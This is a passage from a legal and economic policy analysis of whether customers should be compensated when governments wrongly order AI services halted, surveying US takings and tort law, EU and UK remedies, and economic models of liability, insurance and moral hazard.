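The table compares the shutdown proposals as they stood in December 2026. The entries for the British proposals are based on the narrower reading of the compensation provisions and on the assumption that a court would correct the cross-references in the Lords version.

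| Proposal | Who may order a halt | Who may challenge it | Who may be paid | Source of the money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Homeland Security Secretary | The company that receives the order | Nobody | None | Introduced in July 2026; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless enacted |
| NC12 (UK Commons) | Secretary of State, once regulations allow it | The operator or provider, after enforcement action | Probably only the operator or provider, if the High Court agrees | Not stated; presumably the government | Commons passed the bill without it in June 2026 |
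| Lords version of NC12 (UK) | Secretary of State, once regulations allow it | The operator or provider, now including some firms that build on AI | Probably only the operator or provider, if the High Court agrees | Not stated; presumably the government | Government rejected the idea in September 2026 |
| SB 1047 (California) | A court, if the Attorney General sued | The company sued | Nobody, for a wrongful halt | None | Vetoed in September 2024 |

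## What customers can recover in court without a compensation statute

None of the shutdown bills would compensate customers, so a customer whose computing is wrongly halted must rely on general law. In the United States, it can claim that the government took its property, sue for negligence, or ask a court to set the order aside. A customer that was only a bystander would probably get no money from any of these. British and EU courts are somewhat more open to claims over unlawful orders, though they rarely make a public body pay for an honest mistake.

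### Lost contracts

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A company that rents chips usually has a contract with the provider but owns neither the chips nor the building. The leading case on contracts ruined by a government order arose during the First World War.

In May 1917 the Omnia Commercial Company acquired a contract to buy steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company at less than the market price. That October, before the company had delivered anything, the government requisitioned all the plate Allegheny would make in 1918. Officials told Allegheny not to supply Omnia and threatened to take over the plant if it tried. Omnia put its loss at $990,000.

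In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court agreed that the contract was property and that the requisition had ended it. But it held that the government had not taken Omnia's right to make Allegheny perform the contract, because the government had acquired only the steel. "Frustration and appropriation are essentially different things," the Court wrote. It also worried that a ruling for Omnia would make the government owe money on the huge number of contracts that failed when it took over railways, shipyards and telephone lines during the war.

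A compute customer is in much the same position as Omnia, and in some ways a weaker one. The government used the steel, while an official who halts a workload gets no computing from it. The officials in 1917 also named Omnia's contract in their instructions, whereas an official ordering a shutdown may not know that a bystander customer exists.

The customer has a better claim if the order affects something it owns. Some AI companies keep their own servers in rented data-centre space, and a company that trains a model on rented chips normally owns the resulting weights. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that the law protects weights mainly as trade secrets, which the Supreme Court recognised as property in 1984. If officials took the servers away or published the weights, the owner would have a serious claim. An emergency halt, however,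 usually leaves the owner in possession of its property but unable to use it, and courts are much less willing to order payment for that.

### Temporary restrictions and emergencies

Courts usually judge restrictions on use by three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): the economic impact on the owner, how much the restriction upsets the expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. An owner can win without this balancing if a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of the property, although judges disagree about whether that rule applies to property other than land.

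A temporary halt is unlikely to qualify for the exception. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), landowners near Lake Tahoe could not build for 32 months while planners studied the area, and they argued that they had lost all use of their land for that period. The Supreme Court refused to treat the 32 months as a separate piece of property, because the land would regain its value once the ban ended. It held that courts should apply the *Penn Central* factors instead.

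On this approach, an 18-day halt like the one affecting Fable 5 removes about 5% of a one-year subscription. A customer could reply that a landowner can still build after a delay, but lost chip time can't be used later. That is a fair point about the size of the loss, but the customer would still have to address the other two factors. Its contract may allow the provider to cut off service at a government's request, as AWS's does, which makes it hard for the customer to claim that it expected uninterrupted service. Courts also give the government the most leeway when it acts to protect public safety.

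The Supreme Court has gone further in some emergencies and refused compensation even for physical destruction. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had ordered owners to cut down their red cedars because the trees carried a disease that was killing nearby apple orchards. The Court held that the state could sacrifice one kind of property to save another that it considered more valuable, and did not have to pay for the cedars. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the US Army had blown up oil companies' depots in Manila in 1941 to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The government paid for the fuel it had used or destroyed, but the Court held that it did not have to pay for the depots.

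*National Board of YMCA v. United States* (1969) arose from riots in the Panama Canal Zone. American troops sheltered in a YMCA building and a neighbouring Masonic temple, and rioters then damaged both. The Court refused compensation partly because the troops had been there to protect the buildings. This reasoning applies better to a halt that protects the customer's own systems than to one that protects strangers. A translation agency that loses its model because someone else is using it to attack a power grid is more like the cedar owners in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), whose trees were destroyed to protect other people's apple orchards.

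The government cannot avoid paying just by calling something an emergency. In *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013), the Forest Service had deliberately burned a company's timber while fighting wildfires in California. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears takings claims against the federal government, refused to dismiss the company's claim, holding that the government had to show an actual emergency that made the burning necessary. A company whose servers were destroyed in response to a danger that did not exist could use this decision. It does not help a customer who has lost only a contract, because the government needs an emergency defence only if there was a taking.

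### The 2008 tomato warning

The closest case to a wrongful halt by honest officials arose from a salmonella outbreak. Between 23 April and 1 June 2008, health authorities learned of 57 related infections. On 3 June the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned consumers in New Mexico and Texas that certain raw red tomatoes appeared to be the cause. Four days later it advised shops and restaurants not to sell those types unless they came from places it had cleared. At a press briefing on 13 June, an FDA official said the agency suspected tomatoes from Florida or Mexico.

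The FDA withdrew the warning on 17 July. By then it knew of more than 1,200 cases, according to HortiDaily's *Tomato growers lose millions thanks to false FDA warning*. It had also begun to suspect jalapeño and serrano peppers, which investigators eventually identified as the source. *Seeing Red* (2016) explains that investigators may have taken so long to identify the peppers because cooks use them in small amounts and people did not remember eating them. The warning may therefore have been a reasonable mistake.

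The FDA's warning had nearly the same effect as an order to stop selling tomatoes, though the agency never issued one. Anthony DiMare, whose family's company was among those hit, told Congress that customers turned trucks away and that tomatoes were left in the fields. Law360's *Judge Crushes Claim That FDA Warning Is Akin To A Taking* put the growers' lost revenue at more than $100 million.

Growers, packers and shippers from Florida and south Georgia sued in 2013, arguing that a warning is as bad as a ban for a crop that has to be sold at once. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears large money claims against the United States, dismissed the case because the warning had no legal effect on the growers' property. On appeal, Judge Wallach (2015), in *Dimare Fresh, Inc. v. United States*, rejected that reason but upheld the dismissal. He wrote that official pressure can amount to a taking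 without a formal order, citing a case in which car dealers claimed that the government had made General Motors and Chrysler drop them as a condition of a bailout. But the FDA had not forced anyone to do anything. The growers remained free to sell, and buyers' reaction to new information was not a taking.

The FDA's error did not help the growers' case. Wallach wrote that whether an agency is correct is "academic" in a case about regulatory takings. The court sympathised with the growers but held that Congress should decide how agencies answer for mistaken warnings. The case ended in 2016, when the Supreme Court refused in one line to hear it (*Dimare Fresh, Inc. v. United States*).

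An AI developer that received a shutdown order would not lose for the same reason as the growers, because Wallach distinguished a warning from an instruction not to sell. It could still lose on the *Penn Central* factors. In 2009 the same court, under those factors, overturned an award of several million dollars to Rose Acre Farms, an egg producer that the government had barred from selling fresh eggs from farms linked to salmonella.

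Customers would be in the growers' position if officials only announced that a model was unsafe, or asked a provider to suspend it and the provider agreed. Customers would then probably need to show that the provider had no real choice. According to Fed Circuit Blog's *Dinh v. United States*, the property owners in that case complained that the Federal Circuit had imposed this kind of requirement on people whose property was taken by a third party. The Supreme Court appears to have declined to hear their case in January 2026.

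### Unlawful orders and the eviction ban

Landlords have done better than the tomato growers. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) banned landlords from evicting many tenants who had not paid their rent, to slow the spread of COVID-19. The ban lasted almost a year, until the Supreme Court let a ruling against it take effect because the CDC had very probably exceeded its powers. Landlords then claimed compensation for a taking. The government replied that it owed them nothing because the CDC had lacked the power to issue the ban.

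Judge Prost (2024), in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States*, rejected this defence for a 2–1 majority of the Federal Circuit. If the government were right, she pointed out, officials could occupy someone's property, fight the owner in court for months and then refuse to pay because they never had the right to be there. An unlawful action can still count as the government's own if officials took it in good faith within the normal scope of their duties and Congress had not clearly forbidden it. The CDC met this test, and Congress had even extended the ban for a month.

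Judge Dyk argued in dissent that a century of Supreme Court decisions supported the opposite result. *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025), published by a landlords' association that had backed the suit, reports that he also noted the government's liability could exceed $50 billion. In June 2025 the full court voted 7–3 not to rehear the case. Bisnow reported that Judge Chen agreed with the majority but also found the dissent reasonable, and wrote that only the Supreme Court could settle what "authorized" means. The Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2025) requested an extension to 3 November to seek Supreme Court review. The government got the extension but let the deadline pass, leaving the Court of Federal Claims to determine what the landlords were owed.

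The Supreme Court has not settled whether an eviction ban is a taking, and it declined to hear another landlord's case on the question, *GHP Management* (Jenner & Block, *Supreme Court Won't Be Taking on This Takings Case*).

*Darby* would matter if a court found that the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic exceeded its export powers. If the department had acted in good faith, it could not easily defeat a takings claim by arguing that it lacked authority. But a customer would still have to show a taking. The landlords had an advantage there because the ban forced them to keep people in their buildings who were not paying, which the court treated as a physical occupation. An emergency halt does not put anyone on the customer's property. Prost also repeated the Supreme Court's 2015 distinction between making raisin growers hand over part of their crop, which is a physical taking,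 and banning them from selling it, which is not, even if both cost the growers the same. A halt is much more like the ban on sales.

Takings law therefore does not match any of the five senses of "wrongful". A claim depends on what the government did to someone's property, so courts treat a halt that was unfounded, overbroad or based on a false report much like a correct one. After *Darby*, a claim no longer necessarily fails because the order was unlawful, but unlawfulness does not create a claim either.

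The constitutional rules still give Congress a reason to put compensation in an AI statute. Musser, writing about laws that force AI companies to disclose trade secrets, recommends including a procedure for compensation claims. The Supreme Court approved a pesticide law that sent disputes over the value of trade secrets to arbitration, while an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts tobacco law that provided no means of compensation. A shutdown law with a similar procedure would be easier to defend when an order actually took a developer's property. The Constitution would not require the procedure to cover the developer's customers, so Congress would have to choose to include them.

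### Suing for negligence or to lift the order

A customer who cannot show a taking might sue the government for negligence instead. Sovereign immunity bars such a suit unless Congress has consented to it. Congress consented to many negligence suits in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but the act excludes claims based on "discretionary" functions, even when an official abuses the discretion.

Courts apply the exception in two steps. They first ask whether the official had a choice, or whether a statute, regulation or policy dictated what to do. If the official had a choice, they ask whether it was the kind that could involve weighing public policy, such as safety against economic cost. If so, the claim fails, however badly the official chose. Seaside Farm, a South Carolina tomato grower, sued over the FDA's 2008 warning, claiming about $15 million. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected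 the claim, holding that the exception protects decisions about when to warn the public and how much to tell it.

The same protection would almost certainly cover an official's decision about whether an AI model is dangerous enough to shut down, and about whether to suspend one account or the whole service. The exception therefore defeats most claims over unfounded or overbroad halts. It also defeats most claims over reasonable mistakes, which would be hard to call negligent anyway. An official's decision to believe a false report would usually be protected too.

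A customer has a better chance if an official skipped a mandatory step, such as the consultation that the House bill requires before a halt. But the customer would have to prove that the consultation would have prevented the halt. The Tort Claims Act also excludes claims for interference with contract rights, the most natural description of what happened to the customer. The Act relies on state negligence law, which often denies recovery for purely financial losses. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a gas leak recover income they lost when residents moved away, because the leak had not damaged the businesses' property.

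The remaining option is to ask a court to set the order aside, as Legion LegalTech did. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge unlawful federal actions, but it waives the government's immunity only for "relief other than money damages". A customer who wins gets its service back but no compensation for the time it went without. A small company may recover some of its legal costs if the government's position was not substantially justified. Legion faced an unusual obstacle because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on court review. Legion would probably have had to show that the Commerce Department had plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

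A suit to restore service works best against unlawful halts. Where the normal rules of review apply, it can also succeed against an unfounded or overbroad halt if the official ignored important evidence or an obvious narrower measure, but not if the official made a reasonable mistake. A customer cannot easily seek service and money at the same time. The takings claim for money belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which generally cannot hear it while the customer has another suit pending elsewhere over the same facts. A customer that most needs its model back may therefore have to delay its claim for money.

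### Suing the company that cut the service

A customer might also sue the company that carried out the halt, especially if its carelessness made the halt necessary. Anthony Gantner tried this after the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) repeatedly turned off Californians' power in autumn 2019 to keep its lines from starting wildfires in high winds. He lost power for eight or nine days, according to Courthouse News' *PG&E ducks negligence suit over wildfire prevention shutoffs*, and brought a class action for $2.5 billion. He accepted that the shutoffs were necessary but argued that PG&E had made them so by neglecting its grid for decades. He said the shutoffs left customers with spoiled food, no running water and closed businesses.

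California's Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. A state law prevents courts from interfering with the work of the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates PG&E. Justice Liu (2023), in *Gantner v. PG&E Corp*, reasoned that the commission had told utilities to weigh the fire danger against the harm of losing power. A utility that might owe billions for a shutoff could start weighing its own liability too. The court left open whether a customer could sue over a shutoff that broke the commission's rules.

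The commission had found many violations in 2019. PG&E's website had failed, its outage maps were wrong, and it had given about 50,000 customers no advance warning, including about 1,100 enrolled in a programme for people with medical needs. The commission fined PG&E $106 million but has no power to award damages to customers. Liu acknowledged that some people might never be compensated and said they should take this up with the legislature.

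After pressure from Governor Gavin Newsom, PG&E did give customers affected by the shutoff that began on 9 October 2019 a bill credit of $100 per household or $250 per business. The credits totalled about $86 million, roughly 3% of what Gantner's class action sought, and the commission later counted them towards the fine. Customers received them quickly and without having to prove a loss, but a restaurant that had thrown out thousands of dollars' worth of food got the same $250 as an office that had closed for an afternoon. The credits also covered only one of that autumn's shutoffs.

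The law that barred Gantner's claim does not apply to AI companies. A customer could try a similar claim against a developer whose weak safeguards had led to an order, although the customer's contract with the developer would probably exclude most of the losses. If Congress gives a federal agency close control over AI shutdowns, developers may argue, as PG&E did, that private lawsuits would interfere with that control. A shutdown statute could avoid the dispute by stating whether customers keep their claims.

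### Claims in the EU and Britain

Under European law, recovery depends more on whether the authority broke the law. Someone claiming damages from an EU institution must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect individuals, and a loss that the breach directly caused. Much the same test applies when a member state breaks EU law. If the authority had wide discretion, the breach is serious enough only if the authority manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits of that discretion. The test would apply if the European Commission misused its power under the EU's AI Act to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

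Under EU law, a claim against a state can succeed even if officials only issued a warning. In *AGM-COS.MET* (2007), an Italian manufacturer sued Finland after a Finnish safety official publicly called the company's vehicle lifts dangerous. The EU's Court of Justice held that Finland could be liable if people would reasonably have taken the statements for the state's official position. EU rules left member states no discretion to obstruct sales of lifts that met the required standards, so breaking those rules was serious enough for liability. The American tomato growers could not have brought such a claim, and they might have lost even under the European test because the FDA had considerable discretion.

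Bystanders are less likely to recover compensation. In *FIAMM* (2008), an Italian battery maker with no connection to the banana trade sought compensation after the United States put heavy duties on its products in retaliation for the EU's banana import rules. The Court of Justice rejected the claim and held that EU law provided no compensation for losses caused by lawful legislation. An emergency halt is an individual decision rather than legislation, which leaves a little room to argue that the ruling does not apply, but EU courts do not appear to have ever ordered payment for a lawful one. In practice, the EU test covers unlawful halts, and overbroad or unfounded ones where the error was glaring. An official who made a reasonable mistake, or honestly believed a convincing false report, would rarely have committed a serious enough breach.

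British law gives no general right to damages for an unlawful official decision, and *Trent Strategic Health Authority v Jain* (2009) shows how harsh the result can be. A health authority got a magistrate to cancel a nursing home's registration without first telling the owners. The residents had to leave at once, and the business was ruined. A tribunal overturned the order about four months later and found there had been no good reason for it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still held that the authority owed the owners no duty of care, because the power existed to protect residents and officials might hesitate to use it if they also had to protect the owners.

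An owner can recover for misfeasance in public office if an official acted out of malice, or knew that an order was unlawful and would probably cause harm. The claim also covers officials who were reckless about both the order's lawfulness and the probable harm. It could apply to an official who ordered a halt based on a report they knew was false, but not to one who believed the report.

The Human Rights Act 1998, which was not yet in force when the nursing home closed, is more promising. It protects "possessions" from unlawful or disproportionate interference and lets courts award damages when needed to remedy a breach. In *Breyer Group v Department of Energy and Climate Change* (2015), solar companies sought damages for contracts they lost after the government unlawfully proposed to cut subsidies early. The Court of Appeal accepted that signed contracts were possessions, but business the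 companies only hoped to win was not.

A British software firm might therefore be able to claim for signed contracts it lost because of an unlawful or badly overbroad halt, whereas *Omnia* would be an obstacle for an American firm. The British firm would still have to show that ministers had exceeded the considerable latitude courts allow them in an emergency. If ministers had made a reasonable mistake based on alarming evidence, the firm would probably get nothing.

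## Economic models of who should pay for a mistaken halt

Courts leave most halted customers without compensation, especially when officials made a reasonable mistake. A statute could require compensation, but it would also affect how people behave. Someone who must pay for mistakes may stop reporting dangers, and a customer who expects compensation may not arrange a backup. Officials might become more careful if their mistakes cost the government money, though scholars disagree about this. Economists have modelled these effects, mostly for land that a government takes or restricts, and some of their assumptions don't hold for AI computing.

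### When a halt is worth the risk of a mistake

Let p be the chance that a suspected danger is real, H the harm that a halt would then prevent, and L the loss to customers if the danger is not real. (H is what remains after subtracting customers' losses from a justified halt.) On average, a halt prevents harm worth pH and causes needless losses of (1 − p)L. It is worth making when

pH > (1 − p)L.

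Suppose an agency suspects that a model is helping attackers break into a payment network. A halt would prevent $500 million in harm (H) if the agency is right and cost customers $10 million (L) if it is wrong. If the probability that the agency is right (p) is 5%, the halt on average prevents $25 million of harm and causes $9.5 million of needless losses. The agency should order the halt, even though there is a 95% chance that the danger isn't real. The break-even point is p = L/(H + L), which here is just under 2%. If p is only 0.5%, the halt on average prevents $2.5 million of harm and causes $9.95 million of needless losses, so the agency should leave the model running.

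A sensible policy can therefore produce far more mistaken halts than correct ones. If a statute required compensation for every mistaken halt, many payments would follow good decisions, so it would be wrong to treat each one as evidence that an official had failed.

Officials can use the same numbers to decide when to check before ordering a halt. Suppose an hour's check would reliably expose a false alarm. At p = 5%, checking first saves customers $9.5 million on average. It costs $25 million multiplied by the chance that the attack succeeds during that hour and a halt would have stopped it. Checking first is better unless that chance is above 38%.

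### Requesters who must pay for their mistakes

The person who reports a danger usually gets only a small part of the benefit. A cloud company that reports the attack on the payment network mostly protects banks and shops. Suppose it gains a tenth of the benefit but must cover customers' full losses whenever the danger turns out not to be real, as it might under a large security bond. At p = 5%, the company would expect to gain $2.5 million and pay $9.5 million by reporting, so it stays silent. Its silence makes society $15.5 million worse off on average.

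| Chance the danger is real | Harm prevented, on average | Needless loss, on average | Is a halt worth making? | Requester's share of the benefit | Does the requester report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2.5 million | $9.95 million | No | $0.25 million | No |
| 5% | $25 million | $9.5 million | Yes | $2.5 million | No |
| 20% | $100 million | $8 million | Yes | $10 million | Yes |

This requester reports a danger only when p is above about 17%, although a halt is worth making from about 2%. One solution is to reduce its liability in proportion to its share of the benefit. If it had to pay only a tenth of customers' losses, then at p = 5% it would compare an expected benefit of $2.5 million with an expected liability of $0.95 million and report the danger. At p = 0.5% it would compare $0.25 million with $0.995 million and correctly stay silent. Public funds would have to cover the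 other nine tenths for customers to be fully compensated.

Reduced liability can fail to deter a competitor from making unwarranted reports. Suppose a rival developer expects to gain $2 million in sales from any halt, justified or not. At p = 0.5%, reduced liability would cost the rival about $1 million on average, so it would still send the report. Full liability would cost it $9.95 million on average and deter that report, but would also deter it from reporting at p = 5%, when a halt is worth making. A legislature could require a higher bond from competitors if officials could identify them.

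Liability limited to knowingly false notices avoids deterring honest requesters, because they owe nothing when they are wrong. It may also deter an outright liar. If the rival invented a report to gain $2 million and would owe $10 million if found liable, it would lose on average if customers had more than a one in five chance of proving the lie. But if the rival half-believed a report based on thin evidence, customers could hardly ever prove that it knew the report was false, so it could collect its $2 million at almost no risk. The halt would leave everyone else worse off on average. Extending liability to reckless reports would catch some of these rivals but also deter some honest reports.

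Damages also fail to deter people who cannot pay them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Shavell's model assumes that people can reduce the chance of an accident by taking care, that victims can't affect that chance, and that those who cause accidents may have too little money to cover the harm. Under strict liability, people with very few assets take no care, and others take more care the more they have to lose. A negligence rule leads some of them to take more care, because they aren't liable if they take proper care.

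Suppose a requester has $3 million and could spend $200,000 on checking its evidence. The check would cut the chance of a mistaken halt from 10% to 5%, saving customers $500,000 on average. Under strict liability, the check saves the requester only $150,000 on average (5% of its $3 million), so it skips the check. Under negligence, the requester is liable only if it skips the check. Skipping would cost it $300,000 on average (10% of $3 million), so it pays for the check. But to apply negligence, courts would need to know what a careful requester does, and nobody has settled that for reports about AI.

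Shavell's model covers activities whose benefits go to the people who carry them out. Reporting a danger mostly benefits others, so having little money can lead to a better decision. A requester with $1 million who gains a tenth of the benefit would face an expected loss of only $0.95 million at p = 5%, and would report the attack on the payment network. The same limit on losses also protects a rival that sends its report through a company with no assets.

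A bond ensures there is money to pay, but some requesters could not afford one. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that requiring assets or insurance can improve people's decisions but can also undesirably exclude those with few assets. A university researcher who finds a dangerous flaw probably cannot post $10 million. Compulsory insurance costs less up front, but Shavell's earlier paper shows that it can make people less careful if insurers cannot observe their behavior. Insurance works especially poorly when requesters lie, because a policy that covers conduct against public policy may be void. Shavell suggests criminal penalties for people whose assets are too small for damages to deter them. A public fund could cover the losses they cannot pay.

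### Customers who expect compensation

Compensation can encourage customers to depend too heavily on a service that the government might halt. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) showed that full compensation has this effect on landowners. *Regulatory Takings* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011) sets out a simple version of that model.

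A landowner spends x dollars on improvements, which give the land a private value of V(x). There is a chance q that the government takes the land, in which case the public gets a fixed benefit B and the improvements are lost. The expected value to society is

qB + (1 − q)V(x) − x,

which is highest when (1 − q)V′(x) = 1. V′(x) is the value that one more dollar of improvements adds, so the last dollar spent has to earn enough to make up for the chance that it is wasted. With full compensation the owner receives V(x) whether or not the government takes the land, and keeps spending until V′(x) = 1. This is too much, because the owner ignores the chance of losing the improvements. With no compensation, the owner bears that loss and spends the right amount.

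Suppose a software firm could spend $100,000 adapting its product to one AI model. The work would earn $110,000 if the model stays available and nothing if the government halts it. If the chance of a halt is 20%, the expected return is $88,000, so the firm should not do the work. With full compensation, the firm gets $110,000 either way, so it goes ahead.

This distortion matters less when halts are rare. At a 1% chance of a halt, full compensation changes the firm's decision only for projects that would return at most about 1% more than they cost. Compensation may affect spending on backups more. If a fallback model costs $2,000 a year and would reduce the firm's loss in a halt by $500,000, it saves the firm an expected $5,000 a year at that 1% chance. But a firm that expects full compensation has no financial reason to buy it.

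A statute can compensate customers without encouraging carelessness if the payment doesn't increase with a customer's own spending. The flat bill credits PG&E gave customers in 2019 worked this way. A statute could also limit the payment to what the customer would have lost if it had kept sensible backups.

A levy can also offset the distortion. Miceli and Segerson describe a model by William Fischel and Perry Shapiro in which a tax proportional to property values pays for the compensation. In the software example, the levy would be 20% of the $110,000, or $22,000, which brings the firm's return back to $88,000. The firm then rejects the project even though it would receive full compensation in a halt. But the levy would encourage fallback models only if it were lower for firms that had them.

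The case against compensation also assumes that customers' investments do not affect whether the government acts. Blume and colleagues found that without this assumption, neither full compensation nor zero compensation is generally efficient. Officials may hesitate to shut down a model that hospitals rely on, so a firm that expects no compensation might make its product harder to switch off. Miceli and Segerson show that the best payment is then a fixed sum equal to what the property would be worth with the right amount of investment. Owners overinvest to discourage the government from taking their property if they expect less than this sum, and underinvest to encourage it if they expect more.

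Refusing compensation can also encourage people to act before the government does. Miceli and Segerson cite a study by Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael, which found that landowners were more likely to harvest timber early if it stood near colonies of an endangered woodpecker. An AI company might similarly rush a training run or keep quiet about a model's strange behaviour. Compensation would reduce that temptation, but this is mainly a reason to compensate developers, because bystander customers seldom know about such behaviour.

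### Whether customers could buy insurance instead

In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argued that the risk of a change in government policy is much like other business risks, which people normally manage through markets. He developed the argument mathematically in *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action* (1989). In his model, investors choose how much to invest and how much insurance to buy, and the government may cover part of their losses. He found that the best amount of government relief is zero, even when insurers cannot see how carefully their customers invest.

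The reason is that customers who buy insurance pay for the extra losses their cover causes, while the government pays for them when it provides relief. Take the firm that could buy a fallback model for $2,000 a year. An insurer covering the whole loss would expect to pay out less if the firm bought the fallback, so it could offer a $5,000 cut in the premium, and the firm would buy it. If the government covered 80% of the loss, the insurer would save only $1,000, and a discount of that size would be too small to cover the price of the fallback.

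Kaplow's result depends on a known chance of government action, fair premiums and investors who understand the risk. The government must also stick to its policy on relief, and that policy must not affect its other actions. The first two assumptions are doubtful for AI halts. Insurers have little besides the June 2026 shutdown to help them estimate the chance of a halt. They would also struggle to spread the risk, because a halt to a popular model would cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day.

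Masur and Nash (2010) concluded that private markets cannot provide adequate insurance against changes in the law because insurers cannot price it. Shavell (2024) noted that Blume and Rubinfeld had also observed that insurance against government takings did not exist. Even for land, the Texas Law Review article *Uncompensated Takings* calls the efficiency gains from replacing compensation with private insurance "negligible at best". Kaplow later wrote that readers had often overlooked the qualifications in his 1986 article, and he blamed some of its statements on his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness".

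Kaplow's argument is stronger for large companies. Shareholders who own many different stocks can absorb one company's loss from a halt, so they have little need for government insurance, but the owners of a small legal software firm may have most of their money in it. A fund meant to protect people from risks they cannot spread could reasonably cap payments or exclude large customers. Kaplow also suggests charging a premium in advance when a government does provide cover. For AI, this could be a compulsory levy, set lower for customers with a tested fallback.

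### Whether payments make officials more careful

An agency that ignores customers' losses will order too many halts. At p = 0.5%, a halt prevents $2.5 million of expected harm but causes $9.95 million of expected losses, which the agency disregards. Blume and colleagues call a related problem "fiscal illusion", in which the government counts only costs that appear in its budget. If it does, requiring compensation may be necessary to make the government take people's losses into account.

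Miceli and Segerson proposed a rule that addresses both fiscal illusion and moral hazard. The government pays full compensation if its action was inefficient and nothing if it was efficient. Under this rule, customers would be compensated for a halt when pH was less than (1 − p)L, judged on the evidence officials had. The comparison would use the losses of customers who had taken sensible precautions. If the rule works as intended, officials avoid wasteful halts because the government would have to pay for them. Customers then expect only worthwhile halts, for which they would get nothing, so they keep backups. The government therefore never pays, which also avoids the economic cost of raising taxes.

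In the payment network example, customers would get nothing for a mistaken halt at p = 5% and full compensation at p = 0.5%. The rule therefore excludes most reasonable mistakes from compensation. Customers would also get nothing for a halt that was unlawful but worthwhile. A legislature that wants officials to respect the limits of their power would need a separate remedy for such halts. In practice officials would misjudge some cases, so there would be payments and lawsuits.

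The legal scholar Daryl Levinson has challenged the belief that damages deter public bodies as they deter private wrongdoers, which *In Defense of Making Government Pay* (Gilles, 2001) describes as his main target. A firm that has to pay for its pollution loses profit, but officials respond to votes and political pressure, and compensation from taxes takes nothing from them personally. Levinson argued that making governments pay could even have perverse results. After a mistaken AI halt, for instance, thousands of angry customers might persuade officials to be more careful next time, but those customers may stop complaining if a fund pays them promptly.

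This is a serious objection to relying on a general fund for deterrence. Money judgments against the US government usually come from a central Treasury account, so the agency that made the mistake may not notice the cost. If the payments came out of its own budget, though, the agency could become too reluctant to order halts. Officials get little credit for disasters that never happen. If they counted only a tenth of the harm prevented but all of the compensation, they would refuse worthwhile halts for the same reason that the cloud company stayed silent. But they might fear blame for a disaster much more than the cost of compensation, and then the payments would barely affect their decisions.

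One reply to Levinson is that compensation uses money politicians would rather spend on something else, which gives them a reason to prevent mistakes. This is plausible when the sums are large relative to the budget they come from, but $10 million is tiny for the federal government.

Gilles's reply concerns police officers who violate constitutional rights so clearly that they lose their usual immunity from damages. The right amount of such conduct is zero, so there is no risk of deterring too much of it, and Gilles gives several reasons to expect that damages deter at least some. The same reasoning supports damages against an official who orders a halt knowing that it is illegal, but not against one who acts on alarming evidence that turns out to be wrong, because society needs officials to take some of those risks.

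Deterrence and compensation do not have to go together. Heller and Krier argue in *Deterrence and Distribution in the Law of Takings* that there can be good reasons to make the government pay without compensating every owner, and in other cases to compensate owners without making the government pay. For AI halts, a central fund could compensate customers without charging the agency. Congress could separately charge the agency's budget for halts that an independent review found careless. Levinson's objection would then apply to charging the agency, but not to compensating customers on the ground that they cannot insure themselves.

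### Unknown odds and catastrophic harm

All the calculations so far assume that officials know p. For AI dangers they usually won't, because there are few past incidents to learn from and each new model may behave differently. Suppose the agency in the payment network example put the chance at 5% and an expert witness later put it at 1%. The halt would be worthwhile if the chance were 5% but wasteful if it were 1%. Under Miceli and Segerson's rule, customers' compensation would depend on which estimate a judge preferred.

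Catastrophic harm makes this worse. If H is $500 billion and L is still $10 million, a halt is worth making whenever p is above 0.002%, or one in 50,000. Nobody can estimate the chance of a new kind of disaster that precisely. Almost any suspicion would justify a halt, so customers would almost never receive compensation under the efficiency rule. A requester could also get a halt by describing a worse disaster instead of offering better evidence. That would be hard to punish as a knowing falsehood, since a prediction about an unprecedented event is mostly opinion. Officials would also have to consider that L can be very large. If a halt would cost customers $1 billion, because hospitals and banks depend on the model, the break-even chance rises to about one in 500.

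One argument against compensation is that fear of having to pay will stop officials from ordering worthwhile halts. This argument is weaker when the possible harm is very large. If the probability of harm (p) is 5% and the harm (H) is $500 billion, a halt prevents $25 billion of harm on average. An official who counted only a thousandth of that benefit, or $25 million, would still order the halt if the agency had to pay customers $10 million. Fear of paying is more likely to prevent a worthwhile halt when the danger is moderate.

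A statute could remove the need to estimate p by requiring compensation whenever the danger turns out not to have been real, but it would then need fixed payments or a levy to control moral hazard. Someone would still have to decide afterwards whether the danger had been real, and people still disagree about that in the case of the June 2026 shutdown.

Overbroad halts are easier to judge. If suspending a single account would have stopped the attack just as quickly, shutting the model down for everyone else prevented no additional harm and was wasteful whatever p and H are. A court would only have to decide whether the narrower order was available and would have worked. If so, bystander customers could recover under Miceli and Segerson's rule without anyone estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

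## How government-funded compensation schemes have worked

Governments that compensate people for losses from emergency measures seldom apply the economists' efficiency rule. They have paid for healthy animals they destroyed and for crops that nobody would buy after a mistaken warning, often without asking whether officials had decided sensibly. None of these schemes covers computing, but they show how a legislature can define a claim and how long claimants wait for payment.

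### Wartime control of communications

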